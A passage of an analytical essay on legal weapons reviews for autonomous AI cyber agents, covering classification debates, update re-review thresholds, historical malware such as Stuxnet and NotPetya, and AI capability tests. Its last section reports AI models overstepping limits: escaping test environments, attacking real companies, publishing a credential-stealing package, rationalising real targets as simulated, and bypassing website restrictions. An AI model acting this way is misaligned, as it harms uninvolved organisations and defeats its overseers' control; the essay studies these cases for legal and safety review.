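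Goussac and Liivoja see this as a reason to take reviews more seriously. Military AI has no verification system like those for nuclear and chemical weapons, so national reviews are the main way a state can show others that its systems can operate lawfully. Diplomats call such reviews a confidence-building measure. A state can keep the results and technical details secret if it is open about how it conducts reviews, at what points in a system's life, and against what standards.

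A government could announce that it tests every cyber agent on a simulated network containing civilian machines, and that it repeats the tests whenever the model changes. Its rivals would learn nothing from this about its targets. Britain told the Geneva group that exchanging practice in this way builds "international confidence", but Turkey insisted that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

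Such openness can build only limited confidence. A government can publish an excellent procedure and ignore it, and outsiders can't tell whether a particular agent went through it. A published procedure still lets a country's own parliament, and allies planning joint operations, ask whether officials followed it. Nayak and colleagues go further, proposing that a panel with an independent expert on AI governance review each autonomous cyber weapon and that the state submit the findings to the ICRC within 90 days of the weapon being ready. Forces could use the agent for almost three months before anyone outside saw the findings, and governments that classify all their reviews are unlikely to agree even to that.

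Løvold concludes that governments serious about new rules must now pursue them outside the convention, where Russia and the United States would have no veto. But a treaty made that way would bind only the states that joined it, and critics can fairly say that careful states would give up a capability their rivals kept.

The strength of that objection depends on how useful an unpredictable agent is. The rules on distinction and precautions bind a state whatever its enemy does, so a state already can't lawfully use an agent in an armed conflict if the agent can't comply with them. Ukraine, which is at war with one of the two states that blocked negotiations, told the Geneva group that any responsible user must want a reliable and predictable system. A commander has practical reasons to refuse an agent she can't predict, since it might expose her operation or break an ally's computers before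 reaching the target.

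## What is being certified, and when it must be reviewed again

A commander who wants a predictable agent needs to know exactly what her lawyer cleared and whether that clearance still covers the agent she has today. With a rifle, both answers are obvious because a soldier's rifle works the same way as the one tested. An agent's configuration has several parts, and someone may have changed one of them since the tests.

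The legal debate is mostly about cyber tools in general, but a lawyer could draw on it to classify an agent as a weapon, a delivery system for other programs, or a method of warfare. Military practice suggests a fourth possibility, that an agent resembles a trained operator, who needs a qualification instead of a review.

### Weapon, delivery system, method or operator

The Tallinn Manual defines a cyber weapon as a cyber tool that is used, designed or intended to be used to injure or kill people or to damage or destroy objects. Austria's 2024 position, in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Means and methods of cyber warfare*, similarly covers any software "used, designed or intended to be used to conduct an attack". In *Methods and Means of Cyber Warfare*, Boothby (2013) describes how a tool first changes data in the target computer, which affects the service that computer provides, which affects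 whoever relies on the service. If the radar agent stops a program, the air-defence post loses its radar picture and its missiles may not fire. Boothby would look for injury or damage at every stage.

This classification suits the radar agent if disabling a server counts as damage. It excludes the agent when the unit uses it only to map networks, although the agent is then just as likely to enter the wrong machine by mistake.

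Under the Tallinn Manual, a unit could not exempt an agent from legal review by describing it as a delivery system and submitting only the programs it carries, because means of warfare include the systems associated with a cyber weapon. The legal analysis in the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 22* likewise treats a botnet, a network of thousands of hijacked computers, as the means of warfare in an operation that floods a country's emergency services with traffic.

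Reviewing only the programs in an agent's toolkit would also miss a great deal, because the agent may cause harm without them. *Classification of Cyber Capabilities and Operations as Weapons, Means, or Methods* (Biller and Schmitt, 2019) contrasts Stuxnet, which followed prewritten instructions, with the 2015 operation against Ukraine's power grid, in which an intruder took control of the equipment in real time. An agent could work like that intruder, for example by logging in with a stolen password and typing a server's own shutdown command.

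Biller and Schmitt reject both classifications. They argue that a means of warfare causes its harm directly, as a bomb does, while code only gives instructions that the target computer carries out. They compare code to a message from an air traffic controller who tells a pilot with a failed altimeter that the plane is at 2,000 feet when it is at 500, causing a crash. The controller is responsible for the crash, but nobody would call the message a weapon.

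Biller and Schmitt hold that a cyber operation can still be a method of warfare. A review of a method covers a category of operations and the techniques used in it, so a state could conduct a single review of the use of decoy computers that infect intruders, without reviewing each decoy. They prefer this approach partly for practical reasons. Many cyber tools fit only one target, and operators sometimes write code during an operation, so reviewing every piece of code would create an unmanageable number of reviews.

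The argument has not persuaded many governments. Most published national positions refer to both cyber means and cyber methods, and according to a post on the international law site Völkerrechtsblog, they favour deciding case by case. The law professor David Fidler objects that the law already takes account of the indirect effects of germs, and that the indirect effects of malware can be just as close and severe. Biller and Schmitt answer that a biological virus damages cells by itself, whereas malware needs the computer to carry out its instructions.

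Their analogy fits AI agents less well for a different reason. In their example, a person decides what the message says, but an agent composes the messages it sends to other computers, so it also does the controller's job. Reviewing the technique of "disabling a server remotely" would not show whether a particular agent picks the right server. If two units used the same technique with agents whose error rates differed tenfold, one review of the technique would cover both.

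US Army Cyber Command trains its AI agents to the same standards as people, according to its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, whose conference remarks are reported in AFCEA's *The 'Delicate Dance' of Balancing Speed, Scale and Risk in Agentic AI* (2026). A new group of about ten people trains each agent in a work role, such as data engineering or exploitation analysis, and the agent has a job qualification record. It then goes on a mission "with a human watching". If it makes a mistake, its trainers show it the right way and it "retrains itself". The command has 17 "agentic mission elements", and Eubank said that people still take responsibility for every risk.

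Eubank was describing training, and did not offer it as a substitute for legal review. But someone could argue that an agent that passes a hacker's tests needs no legal review, since states do not review their human hackers as weapons. The tests would at least show how the agent performs the work, which a review of its code cannot.

Passing a test shows less about an agent than about a human analyst, because the examiner can assume that the analyst already knows things the test does not cover, such as what a hospital is for. An agent's pass is good evidence only for situations like those in the test, and an agent that retrains itself afterwards is no longer quite the one that passed. Article 36 has no exception for software that does a human job, and a qualification record does not determine which networks the agent may lawfully enter or what it may do there.

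### Why the answer turns on "attack"

The Tallinn Manual defines a cyber weapon by the kind of harm that would make an operation an attack. If the radar agent stops the server without physically breaking anything, it is a weapon only if loss of function counts as damage.

Governments disagree about whether a cyber operation must cause physical damage to count as an attack under international humanitarian law. According to the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Attack (international humanitarian law)*, Denmark, Israel and Peru require physical damage. Bolivia, Ecuador, France, Germany, Guatemala, Japan and New Zealand accept that disabling a target may be enough. ComplexDiscovery's *When Hacktivists Join the Fight* adds Austria, Costa Rica, Ireland and Italy to the countries that accept loss of function. The ICRC counts any operation designed to disable a computer or network as an attack, whether the attacker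 uses a bomb or code.

Some experts take positions in between. The Tallinn group counted some losses of function as damage but could not agree on the exact threshold. Boothby would count it as damage if a system needed repairs before it could resume work, but not if a temporary shutdown caused only inconvenience.

The narrow reading stays close to the Protocol's phrase "acts of violence" and matches how lawyers treat older technology. Biller and Schmitt point out that an aircraft that jams enemy radar is not a weapon. An agent that stops the radar feed for three hours and then restores it does much the same thing, so it would be odd if only the agent needed a weapons review.

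The main argument for the broad reading is that the narrow one leaves civilians exposed. Several of the most important protections apply only to attacks, so under it a state could arguably target a civilian computer system as long as it broke nothing. In July 2026 the ICRC's *Preventing ICT Threats to Civilian Populations in Times of Armed Conflict* warned that cyber operations in recent conflicts had severely disabled civilian infrastructure without physical damage. The broad reading fits the purpose of the rules better, but it needs a lower limit, or restarting one clerk's computer could count as an attack.

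Small differences in what the agent does would therefore change whether its action counts as an attack. If it stopped the radar program for three hours, a lawyer applying Denmark's position would see no attack, and one applying Germany's would have to ask whether three hours was long enough. If it erased the operating system and technicians needed a day to restore it, Boothby would probably find damage. If it burned out the power supply, all three would agree that it was an attack.

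The Tallinn Manual counts some operations short of an attack, such as interfering with the enemy's communications, as methods of warfare. Parties to the Protocol would therefore have to review these operations even if they are not attacks, but Israel, which takes the narrow view of attack, is not a party.

The Tallinn experts held that an operation is also an attack if it harms bystanders, even if the target itself suffers no qualifying damage. For an agent, much of this risk lies in the machines it passes through. If tests showed that it broke a civilian computer in one run out of fifty, a lawyer would have to decide whether the operation was "reasonably expected" to cause damage, and the law sets no numerical threshold.

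### When a commercial model becomes reviewable

A general-purpose model becomes a weapon when people develop, modify or deploy it to produce military effects. A model that drafts letters for an insurance company is not a weapon. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that neither a model's architecture nor the computing power used to train it can make it a weapon.

The unit assembles the radar agent in steps. It buys access to a commercial model, connects the model to a network scanner and a set of stolen passwords, and then gives it a mission. Vestner and Borgesano, in their Lieber Institute article, think states should review software that wasn't developed for military purposes when they acquire it for use in conflict. On that view, the duty to review arises at the first step if the unit is buying the model in order to fight with it. But a reviewer has little to examine until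 the unit has added the tools.

Gupta and Reddie would also call an AI system weaponised if it has an "objective immediate capability" to cause certain kinds of harm, whatever its developer intended. A system that can write working attacks on unknown software flaws would qualify. They propose this definition for export controls and similar rules, where it helps catch dangers early. It would be too broad as a trigger for weapons reviews, because an army might have to review the model its payroll office uses to write spreadsheets if the same model was good at finding security flaws.

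An agent that a unit assembles for hostile use needs review, even if it runs on a commercial model built for office work. Biller and Schmitt exclude equipment that nobody built for hostile operations, so a roadside bomb is a means of warfare but the mobile phone that sets it off is not. One could argue that this also exempts commercial models, but the phone only passes on a person's signal, while the model decides which computer to enter and what to do there.

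### The unit a reviewer could examine

Lawyers could review the model, the agent configuration, or the configuration together with a particular mission. Reviewing the model alone would require less testing, because one set of tests could serve every unit that used it, but a commander would learn little from the review. A model without credentials or a network cannot enter a hospital's computer, so nobody can measure how often it would do so if it had them. Boothby saw the same problem with cyber tools in general. A tool may be so generic when a state buys it that any legal advice is speculative, because the harm depends on what the target computer connects to and who relies on it.

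The configuration is the smallest unit whose behaviour engineers can measure. They can keep an exact copy, run it hundreds of times on a simulated network and count its mistakes. The lawyer can then name that copy in the approval. These tests won't show whether a real radar server also runs a town's ambulance dispatch.

A review of the configuration and the mission together could answer that question, but the unit would then need a new review for each operation. *Easier Said than Done* (Brown and Metcalf 2014), which draws on experience advising commanders about cyber operations, concluded that treating every cyber technique as a weapon was impractical. Reviewing every use of an agent from scratch would be even less practical.

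A workable compromise is to review a configuration for a stated class of missions. For example, the lawyer might clear one copy of the agent for use against named servers in networks that only enemy forces use, with no permission to erase anything. Before each operation, the commander's legal adviser would confirm that the target network fits the description. Boothby similarly recommends keeping the review of cyber weapons at the development stage and recording in the documents on use which types of attack need further advice.

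This approach borrows from both sides of the classification dispute. The reviewer examines one particular tool, like those who call cyber tools weapons, and approves a category of operations, like Biller and Schmitt. She would then ask for the same tests whether she called the agent a weapon, a delivery system or a method, so the label matters much less. A qualification record like those at Army Cyber Command could supply some of the test results.

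### Significant and minor changes

The Tallinn Manual distinguishes significant changes from minor ones by whether they alter a tool's operational effects. For fixed-target code, an engineer can often tell which kind a change is by reading the altered lines. This doesn't work for an agent, because nobody can read a change to a model and work out how the agent will behave. Changing a few words in an agent's instructions may affect its behavior more than giving it a new hacking tool.

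The US Air Force avoids part of the problem. Its 2018 instruction requires legal reviews of relevant cyber capabilities that it has "acquired or modified", with no mention in that phrase of how large the modification must be. Applied strictly to agents, this could mean a review every time somebody rewrote a sentence. The Tallinn line is more practical if states attach sensible defaults to it:

| Change | Example for the radar agent | Default |
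|---|---|---|
| New model version | The supplier replaces the model with its successor | Significant: repeat all the tests |
| Changed instructions | "Stop if unsure" becomes "stop if the risk is serious" | Significant if it affects targets, permitted actions or when to stop; otherwise repeat some tests |
| Added tool or credential | The agent receives a program that erases disks | Significant if the agent can now reach or do something new |
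| Memory gathered during a mission | The agent notes which machines are decoys | Normal use during that mission; significant if the notes go into another |
| Code the agent writes | The agent writes a script to stop the radar program | Normal use if the script stays within the limits and ends with the mission; otherwise significant |

A new model version should get the strictest treatment because it can alter everything the agent does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) treats updates, retraining and continuous learning in the field the same way, because the system in use is no longer the one that was reviewed. An approval should therefore name the model version, and the unit should obtain a version that the supplier cannot replace without notice.

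Added tools and credentials are easier to judge because they change the worst the agent could do. A lawyer does not need test results to know that giving the agent a disk-erasing program makes new kinds of damage possible. Changes to technical limits are easier to judge for the same reason. If a working filter confines the agent to ten military computers, a model update cannot let it reach an eleventh. Removing the filter leaves the original review of little use, even if the model is unchanged.

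Changes to the model or its instructions usually have to be tested before anyone can call them minor, and small tests can miss a real difference. Suppose the reviewed version entered the hospital's computer in 2 per cent of runs and the updated one in 4 per cent, doubling the risk to the hospital. With 300 runs of each version, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about seven times in ten. The engineers would need about 1,140 runs of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it.

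They should also compare each version with the one the lawyer reviewed, rather than with the previous update. If five successive updates each raised the error rate by a fifth, no single increase would look alarming, but the final rate would be about two and a half times the original.

Memory is harder to classify because nobody modifies the agent. Keeping notes is part of how it works, so the original tests should include missions long enough for the notes to build up. Reusing the notes in another network can cause mistakes. For example, the agent might learn in one network that every machine whose name begins with "MED" is a decoy. In the next network those machines may belong to a clinic, and the old note would have the same effect as a bad instruction. The unit could wipe the notes after each mission, or treat them as changed instructions and test the agent again.

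Eubank's phrase "retrains itself" could cover either kind of change. If the agent only adds the correction to its notes, the unit has in effect changed the agent's instructions. If the training alters the model, the unit has a new model version. In both cases, fixing one mistake may introduce another, so a correction is a reason to repeat the tests as well as update the qualification record.

Code that the agent writes for itself is the least familiar case, although human operators also write code during operations. The Air Force's definition of a cyber capability includes scripts. Read literally, it would require a lawyer to examine every script that an agent wrote to disrupt an enemy's system, perhaps dozens in a minute. Biller and Schmitt suggest in a footnote that the pace of cyber operations might require automated legal reviews, but someone would also have to review the software that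 performs them.

It makes more sense to treat the scripts as part of the agent's behaviour. If the agent wrote its own scripts throughout the tests, the results already reflect them. But if a script can spread or keep running after the agent has finished, the unit has a separate tool that nobody tested. *Law at the Speed of AI* raises the same concern about an agent that copies itself to other computers, since the review would not cover a copy made afterwards. A reviewer could address both problems by forbidding the agent to copy itself or leave code running, and by asking engineers to enforce the ban where they can.

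### What would settle the two disputes

Governments could settle the classification dispute by agreeing on what counts as an attack. They can discuss this in the United Nations' Global Mechanism, which covers the security of information technology and held its first substantive plenary session in New York in July (CADE, *ICRC calls for stronger application of international humanitarian law to cyber operations*, 2026). Agreement will probably come slowly. In *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations* (2026), Biggio and Kastelic expect views on the law to converge gradually and think complete uniformity is unlikely.

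A state could, without waiting, require a review of any agent that can disrupt or damage another party's systems, whatever its legal label or first intended use. This would include agents acquired for spying.

The dispute about how long a review lasts depends more on measurement. An armed force could test every new version of an agent on the same networks, under the same technical limits, and record how much the error rates changed. If many updates in a row made little difference, a short check after each update might be enough. But if an occasional update doubled the rate at which the agent entered protected computers, every update would need the full tests.

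Lawyers and commanders would still have to decide how large an increase is "significant", preferably before anyone sees the results for an update the unit is eager to use. They might, for instance, require a new review if the agent causes any new kind of damage or its error rate rises by more than half.

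## How code with fixed targets finds them

An agent's error rate is easier to judge when compared with the record of fixed-target code that states have already released, since the unit could use such code against the radar server instead. Stuxnet reached computers in more than 155 countries and appears to have damaged a single plant. NotPetya entered networks through Ukrainian tax software and disrupted ports around the world.

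A reviewer has to judge three kinds of target discrimination separately, because code can do well on one and badly on another. The first is which computers the code gets into. The second is which computers it changes or breaks something on. The third is what effects follow, including for people who rely on an affected computer without knowing it. A worm, which is a program that copies itself between computers, might enter thousands of civilian machines and do nothing to them. A program that never leaves one military server might still shut down an ambulance dispatch system that runs on the same server.

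### The limits that authors build in

Malware authors have built limits into their code almost since malware began. *A Control Measure Framework to Limit Collateral Damage and Propagation* (Raymond, Conti and colleagues, 2013) catalogues the limits in 18 programs dating from 1982 to 2012.

The simplest limit is for the code to check the computer's operating system, language settings or attached equipment, and stop if they don't match the target. An early version of the Conficker worm, for example, did not infect computers with Ukrainian keyboard settings.

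A stricter method is to lock the payload, the part of the code that does the damage. The developer encrypts it with a key that the code can work out only from details of the target machine, so the payload stays scrambled on any other computer. Gauss, a program found in 2012, used this method, and security researchers had still not managed to read its payload when Raymond and colleagues wrote about it. A mistake in an ordinary check may let the payload run in the wrong place, but a wrong key produces nothing usable.

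Expiry dates limit how long code can cause trouble. Welchia, a worm of 2003, shut itself down at the start of 2004.

Authors can also limit how far their code spreads, but these limits can be weaker than they seem. Melissa, an email worm of 1999, sent itself to only 50 people in each victim's address book. Each new copy could do the same, so three rounds could have reached 125,000 people if everyone had opened the message. Shamoon, which erased disks at the oil company Saudi Aramco in 2012, was more tightly confined because it spread through shared network drives, which kept it inside the company.

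Finally, people can control each step. The hackers who attacked Sony's film studio in 2014 spent months inside its network and chose which systems to enter. The operators of Flame, a spying program, could send a command that wiped it from a computer. This control needs a connection to the code, which an attacker may not have if the target is cut off from the internet.

A precise check that limits code to its target also reveals that target to anyone who finds the code. Raymond and colleagues point out that Iran might have tightened its defences if somebody had analysed Stuxnet before it did its damage. An attacker who cares more about secrecy than about civilians therefore has a reason to leave such checks out.

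### Stuxnet

According to Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, Stuxnet had infected about 100,000 computers by 29 September 2010, around 60 per cent of them in Iran. The true total was probably higher, because Symantec could count only computers that were able to contact the attackers' servers. Kaspersky's *Stuxnet* (2014) puts the total in the hundreds of thousands.

The damaging part was far more selective. It looked for one type of Siemens industrial controller, linked to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set the speed of motors) from two particular manufacturers, one Iranian and one Finnish. If it found them, it monitored the motors for about 13 days to confirm that they were running at the expected speeds before changing those speeds.

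Stuxnet therefore discriminated poorly in where it spread but very well in where it acted. The Tallinn Manual's experts, whom CCDCOE cites, would not call such malware indiscriminate. Mačák reaches the same conclusion about the fictional malware in Scenario 10. Stuxnet's other victims still had to pay to remove it.

Stuxnet's effect on the Natanz enrichment plant is uncertain. Langner (2013) explains in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that nobody has published how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems visible in inspectors' reports from 2009 could in theory have had another cause. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* also found the overall effect hard to assess.

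The code spread widely partly by design. Symantec later found an older version, in circulation by November 2007, that spread only through infected engineering project files. Later versions could spread in many more ways, including through USB sticks and flaws in Windows.

How far Stuxnet spread also depended on where the attackers released it. They infected the same Iranian company in June 2009, March 2010 and May 2010. The March release accounts for 69 per cent of the infections that Symantec could trace, and the May release for far fewer, although the two versions were almost identical. Kaspersky identifies the company as Behpajooh, an automation firm in Isfahan. In April 2010 the worm passed from there into a network that probably belonged to Iran's largest steelmaker, which had links to dozens of other businesses. By July it had reached companies in Russia and Belarus. A reviewer could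 not have told from the code alone which version would spread more widely.

### NotPetya and Viasat

NotPetya appeared on 27 June 2017, hidden in an update to a tax program that many Ukrainian businesses used. It encrypted the disks of the computers it reached. About 80 per cent of the affected systems were in Ukraine, according to CCDCOE's *NotPetya (2017)*, but it also spread through the internal networks of multinational companies. According to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Danish shipping giant hit by Russian military intelligence agency (GRU)-connected NotPetya malware*, it disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk's loading and unloading at 76 ports and cost the company 1.3 to 1.9 billion kroner.

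A few weeks after the attack, Fortune (2017) reported an estimate of $850 million for the total losses. That was much too low, since six large companies alone later put their combined losses at about $2.3 billion. *Twenty years on* (Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann, 2020) cites estimates of up to $10 billion.

The attackers released NotPetya through a Ukrainian tax program, which limited where it started, but nothing in the code effectively limited where it spread or acted afterwards. A reviewer could have seen from the code alone that it did not look for anything military. Meyer (2018), in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’*, reported that the American and British governments blamed Russia. Russia says that it reviews its weapons, but it is not publicly known whether it reviewed NotPetya. The attack is therefore good evidence of what a state may be willing to release, but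 not of what a competent review would miss.

On 24 February 2022, as Russia invaded Ukraine, intruders entered the management network of KA-SAT, a satellite broadband service owned by Viasat, and sent commands that overwrote the memory of customers' modems. Britain blamed Russia and believed that the main target was the Ukrainian military. Viasat said that the attack cut off several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. In Germany, the manufacturer Enercon lost remote contact with about 5,800 wind turbines, though they kept turning.

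The intruders worked inside one company's network and their commands worked as intended, but the modems belonged to civilians as well as soldiers. The harm came from the choice of target and the systems connected to it, not from a worm that escaped. Testing the commands on a modem in a laboratory would have shown exactly how they disabled it, but not how they would affect wind turbines.

### Precision and intelligence

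Steven Bellovin, Susan Landau and Herbert Lin, who study computer security and policy, argued in a 2017 article that developers can design cyber weapons to be precise. They consider a weapon precise if the attacker can direct it at named targets and it keeps significant harm to everyone else to a minimum. They found that the attacks on Estonia in 2007, Georgia in 2008, Natanz and Sony did no significant damage beyond their intended targets.

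They argue that the attacker needs detailed knowledge of the target's surroundings as well as good design, and usually much more of that knowledge than a bombing raid requires. For example, an attacker who wipes a foreign ministry's mail server may not know that the health ministry uses it too. Damaging a machine can even be worse than destroying it, because other computers may cope with a lost connection but keep relying on wrong data from a damaged machine. The National Academies' *Technology, Policy, Law, and Ethics of U.S. Cyberattack Capabilities* supports their argument, concluding that the indirect effects of cyberattacks usually matter more than the direct ones.

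Getting that knowledge may require breaking in beforehand to look around. If the code has to work without contact with its operators, Bellovin, Landau and Lin propose that it collect some of the intelligence itself, just as a camera on a guided bomb can also detect children near the target. An agent could in principle do this better than fixed-target code, by noticing ambulance software that nobody had told it about.

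CyberSecPolitics' *A review of Bellovin/Landau/Lin's paper on Cyber Weapons* (2016) criticised a draft for treating spying tools and attack tools as one category, and for drawing conclusions about proliferation that history did not support. The published article distinguishes spying from attack, though it still counts code that only copies files as a possible payload of a cyber weapon. Later events partly supported its view of proliferation. NotPetya spread with the help of a hacking tool that the US National Security Agency had possibly developed and that a group of hackers had leaked. But that leak came from theft, whereas Bellovin, Landau and Lin mainly worried that victims would study and reuse a weapon after an attack. Langner shared that worry, because Stuxnet's methods would work against other plants even though its payload would not.

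Researchers also disagree about the wider danger from cyberattacks. One who studied the aftermath of major incidents suggests in War on the Rocks that people may exaggerate the unintended consequences. Gisel and colleagues accept that a cyber operation can sometimes spare civilians harm that a bomb would cause, but they think highly discriminating operations are technically difficult and see a real risk of large effects on civilian services.

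The four cases in the 2017 article show that precision is possible, but they are too few to show that it is usual. "Precise" there means only that the attackers hit what they chose. In Georgia they chose news and financial websites as well as government ones, and in the Sony case they chose a film studio. The rule of distinction would require the chosen target to be a military objective, and no check inside the code can guarantee that.

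### What a reviewer could check

Once a reviewer has found the conditions in the source code that must hold before the program does damage, engineers can test them one at a time. For a program like Stuxnet, they could build one system with 33 converters and another with 32, and confirm that only the first triggers the payload. They could also set the clock past the expiry date, try to open a locked payload on the wrong machine, and count the copies that appear on a cyber range. A few well-chosen tests can be very convincing, because the same code normally does the same thing under the same conditions.

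Limits written into code can contain mistakes. The Morris worm of 1988 checked whether a computer already had a copy, but its author made it ignore the answer one time in seven so that it would be harder to remove. A machine that the worm tried to infect 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies. The worm slowed much of the early internet, which Raymond and colleagues blame on incomplete testing and a poor grasp of how fast it would spread. A test on a small simulated network might have exposed the problem.

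Symantec found that Stuxnet had an unfinished second routine, written for another type of Siemens controller, that lacked the first routine's careful configuration checks. If an engineer updated such a controller from an infected computer, and the controller happened to hold a block of data with a certain number, Stuxnet would change three values in it and might disrupt whatever the controller was running, even at a plant with no connection to uranium. No such accident seems to be publicly known, but a reviewer who tested only the main routine would have missed the possibility.

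Experts can also read the same code differently. Raymond and colleagues report that two of Stuxnet's limits did not work, one meant to delete it from a USB stick after three infections and one meant to remove it after 21 days. Symantec describes the first limit as working. A state reviewing its own code could probably resolve such a disagreement by asking the programmers and testing the code.

Careful fixed-target code sets a high standard for predicting where code will act, and an agent would have to meet it through test runs and technical limits. The standard for predicting the effects that follow is much lower. A reviewer can learn almost nothing about who else depends on the radar server by reading the program, whether or not the program is an agent.

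The agent may need to enter fewer computers than fixed-target code would. Because the unit does not know the route to the server, somebody would have to supply the route to fixed-target code, or the code would have to copy itself from machine to machine until it arrived, as Stuxnet did. An agent might reach the server after entering five computers. If one of the five belonged to a hospital, the reviewer would have to weigh that against a worm that might enter thousands of civilian computers but, if it contained no errors, leave them all working.

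## How reliably AI agents stay on target

An agent sent to disable the radar server needs the ability to reach it and the restraint to leave alone everything its orders do not cover. These are separate qualities, and an able agent with poor restraint may be more dangerous to the hospital along the route than one that never gets past the first firewall. Most public tests measure ability, and much of the best evidence about restraint comes from tests that went wrong.

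### What agents can do

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests AI models on cyber ranges. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview, made by the American company Anthropic, was the first model to finish a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. AISI had divided the attack into 32 steps and estimated that people would need 20 hours to complete them. The model finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

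AISI then built a much harder range called Zero Energy. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

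AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that the network's builders, unlike those of earlier ranges, had not planted a route for the models to find. The models found paths that the builders had not intended. So even the engineers who knew every machine in the network could not have told a lawyer beforehand which machines an agent would enter.

The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave the model a head start. AISI also switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are a poor guide to what a member of the public could do but a better guide to a military agent, because a unit that wants to attack networks would need a model without safeguards that block attacks.

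Results on real products are more mixed. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular set challenges on real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones. GPT-5.6 Sol's success rates were between 14 and 17 per cent, and neither model solved any of the most difficult challenges.

OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber capability, and AISI says its results support that rating. Under OpenAI's definition, a model can qualify by devising and carrying out new strategies for attacking hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal". A commander who names only the radar server gives the agent such a goal.

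None of these results measures restraint. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy as a test of whether models can find and exploit an attack path by themselves, and the headline figures are completed runs, time and cost. A model that broke ten unrelated machines would do as well on those figures as one that touched only the machines it needed. According to AISI, earlier ranges did not penalise models for setting off alerts.

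### What agents do when they can go too far

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw. They then entered the live systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic responded by searching its own records, and *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes what it found.

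Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which one of its Claude models had entered the real systems of an outside organisation. All six were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden data. The instructions described the environment as a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, which supplied the exercises.

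In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its target. Irregular had invented a target company whose name matched a real website's domain. When the model had trouble reaching the invented company, it found the real one online and attacked it, taking passwords and getting into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs, the model eventually recognised in its written reasoning that the system was real, but it did not stop. In two of them, it explained this away by supposing that the real company must be part of the exercise.

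In another run, Claude Mythos 5 found setup instructions for an invented company's staff that included installing a Python package that did not exist. It published a malicious package under that name on the real public registry, where it stayed for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for malware. The package stole that company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into its systems. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the computers was 2026.

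In the sixth run, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It later concluded that the company was unrelated to the exercise and stopped. This was the only one of the six runs that ended because the model recognised a real target. Anthropic sees a possible sign that newer models behave better, but rightly says that three uncontrolled incidents cannot establish this.

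Most of the models' mistakes in these cases followed from a false briefing. The cases may therefore overstate the risk from a military agent, whose operators would tell it that its targets are real. But false briefings are common in war. An agent whose orders say that only soldiers use a network has a similar reason to explain away an ambulance program it finds there. The confusion over names could also happen to an agent with an accurate briefing.

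Six runs out of 141,006, or about one in 23,500, is the wrong figure for a reviewer because most of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to leave its limits. A better figure comes from AISI's tests of Mythos 5, in which AISI had deliberately left internet access on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. That is 21 per cent, although with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be from about 10 to 36 per cent. AISI no longer leaves internet access on as standard.

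Some of these intrusions went unnoticed for months. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company's first search missed one from January 2026, which it found only in August. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. This is good evidence that severe incidents are rare across Anthropic's tests, but it does not show how often an agent goes too far when it has the chance.

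OpenAI has also published cases of its agents misbehaving, 19 of them by mid-October according to Fortune. In June, one of its agents breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that the government did not learn of the breach until September. The American 48-hour notification rule would help little if operators took three months to discover that their agent had entered a hospital's computer.

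### Restrictions in ordinary work

An agent can also exceed its authority when nobody has told it to attack anything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Claude exploited a basic flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it should not have, got around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on its tool for fetching web pages. Anthropic considers the impact minimal, but it has cut live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*).

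An offensive cyber agent's main job is to get around restrictions, which would be a fault in an office assistant. In the radar operation, the agent must get past the enemy's login page but obey its own operators' address list. A model trained to respect every barrier would be useless for the operation, but one trained to defeat barriers might not reliably distinguish the enemy's restrictions from its operators'.

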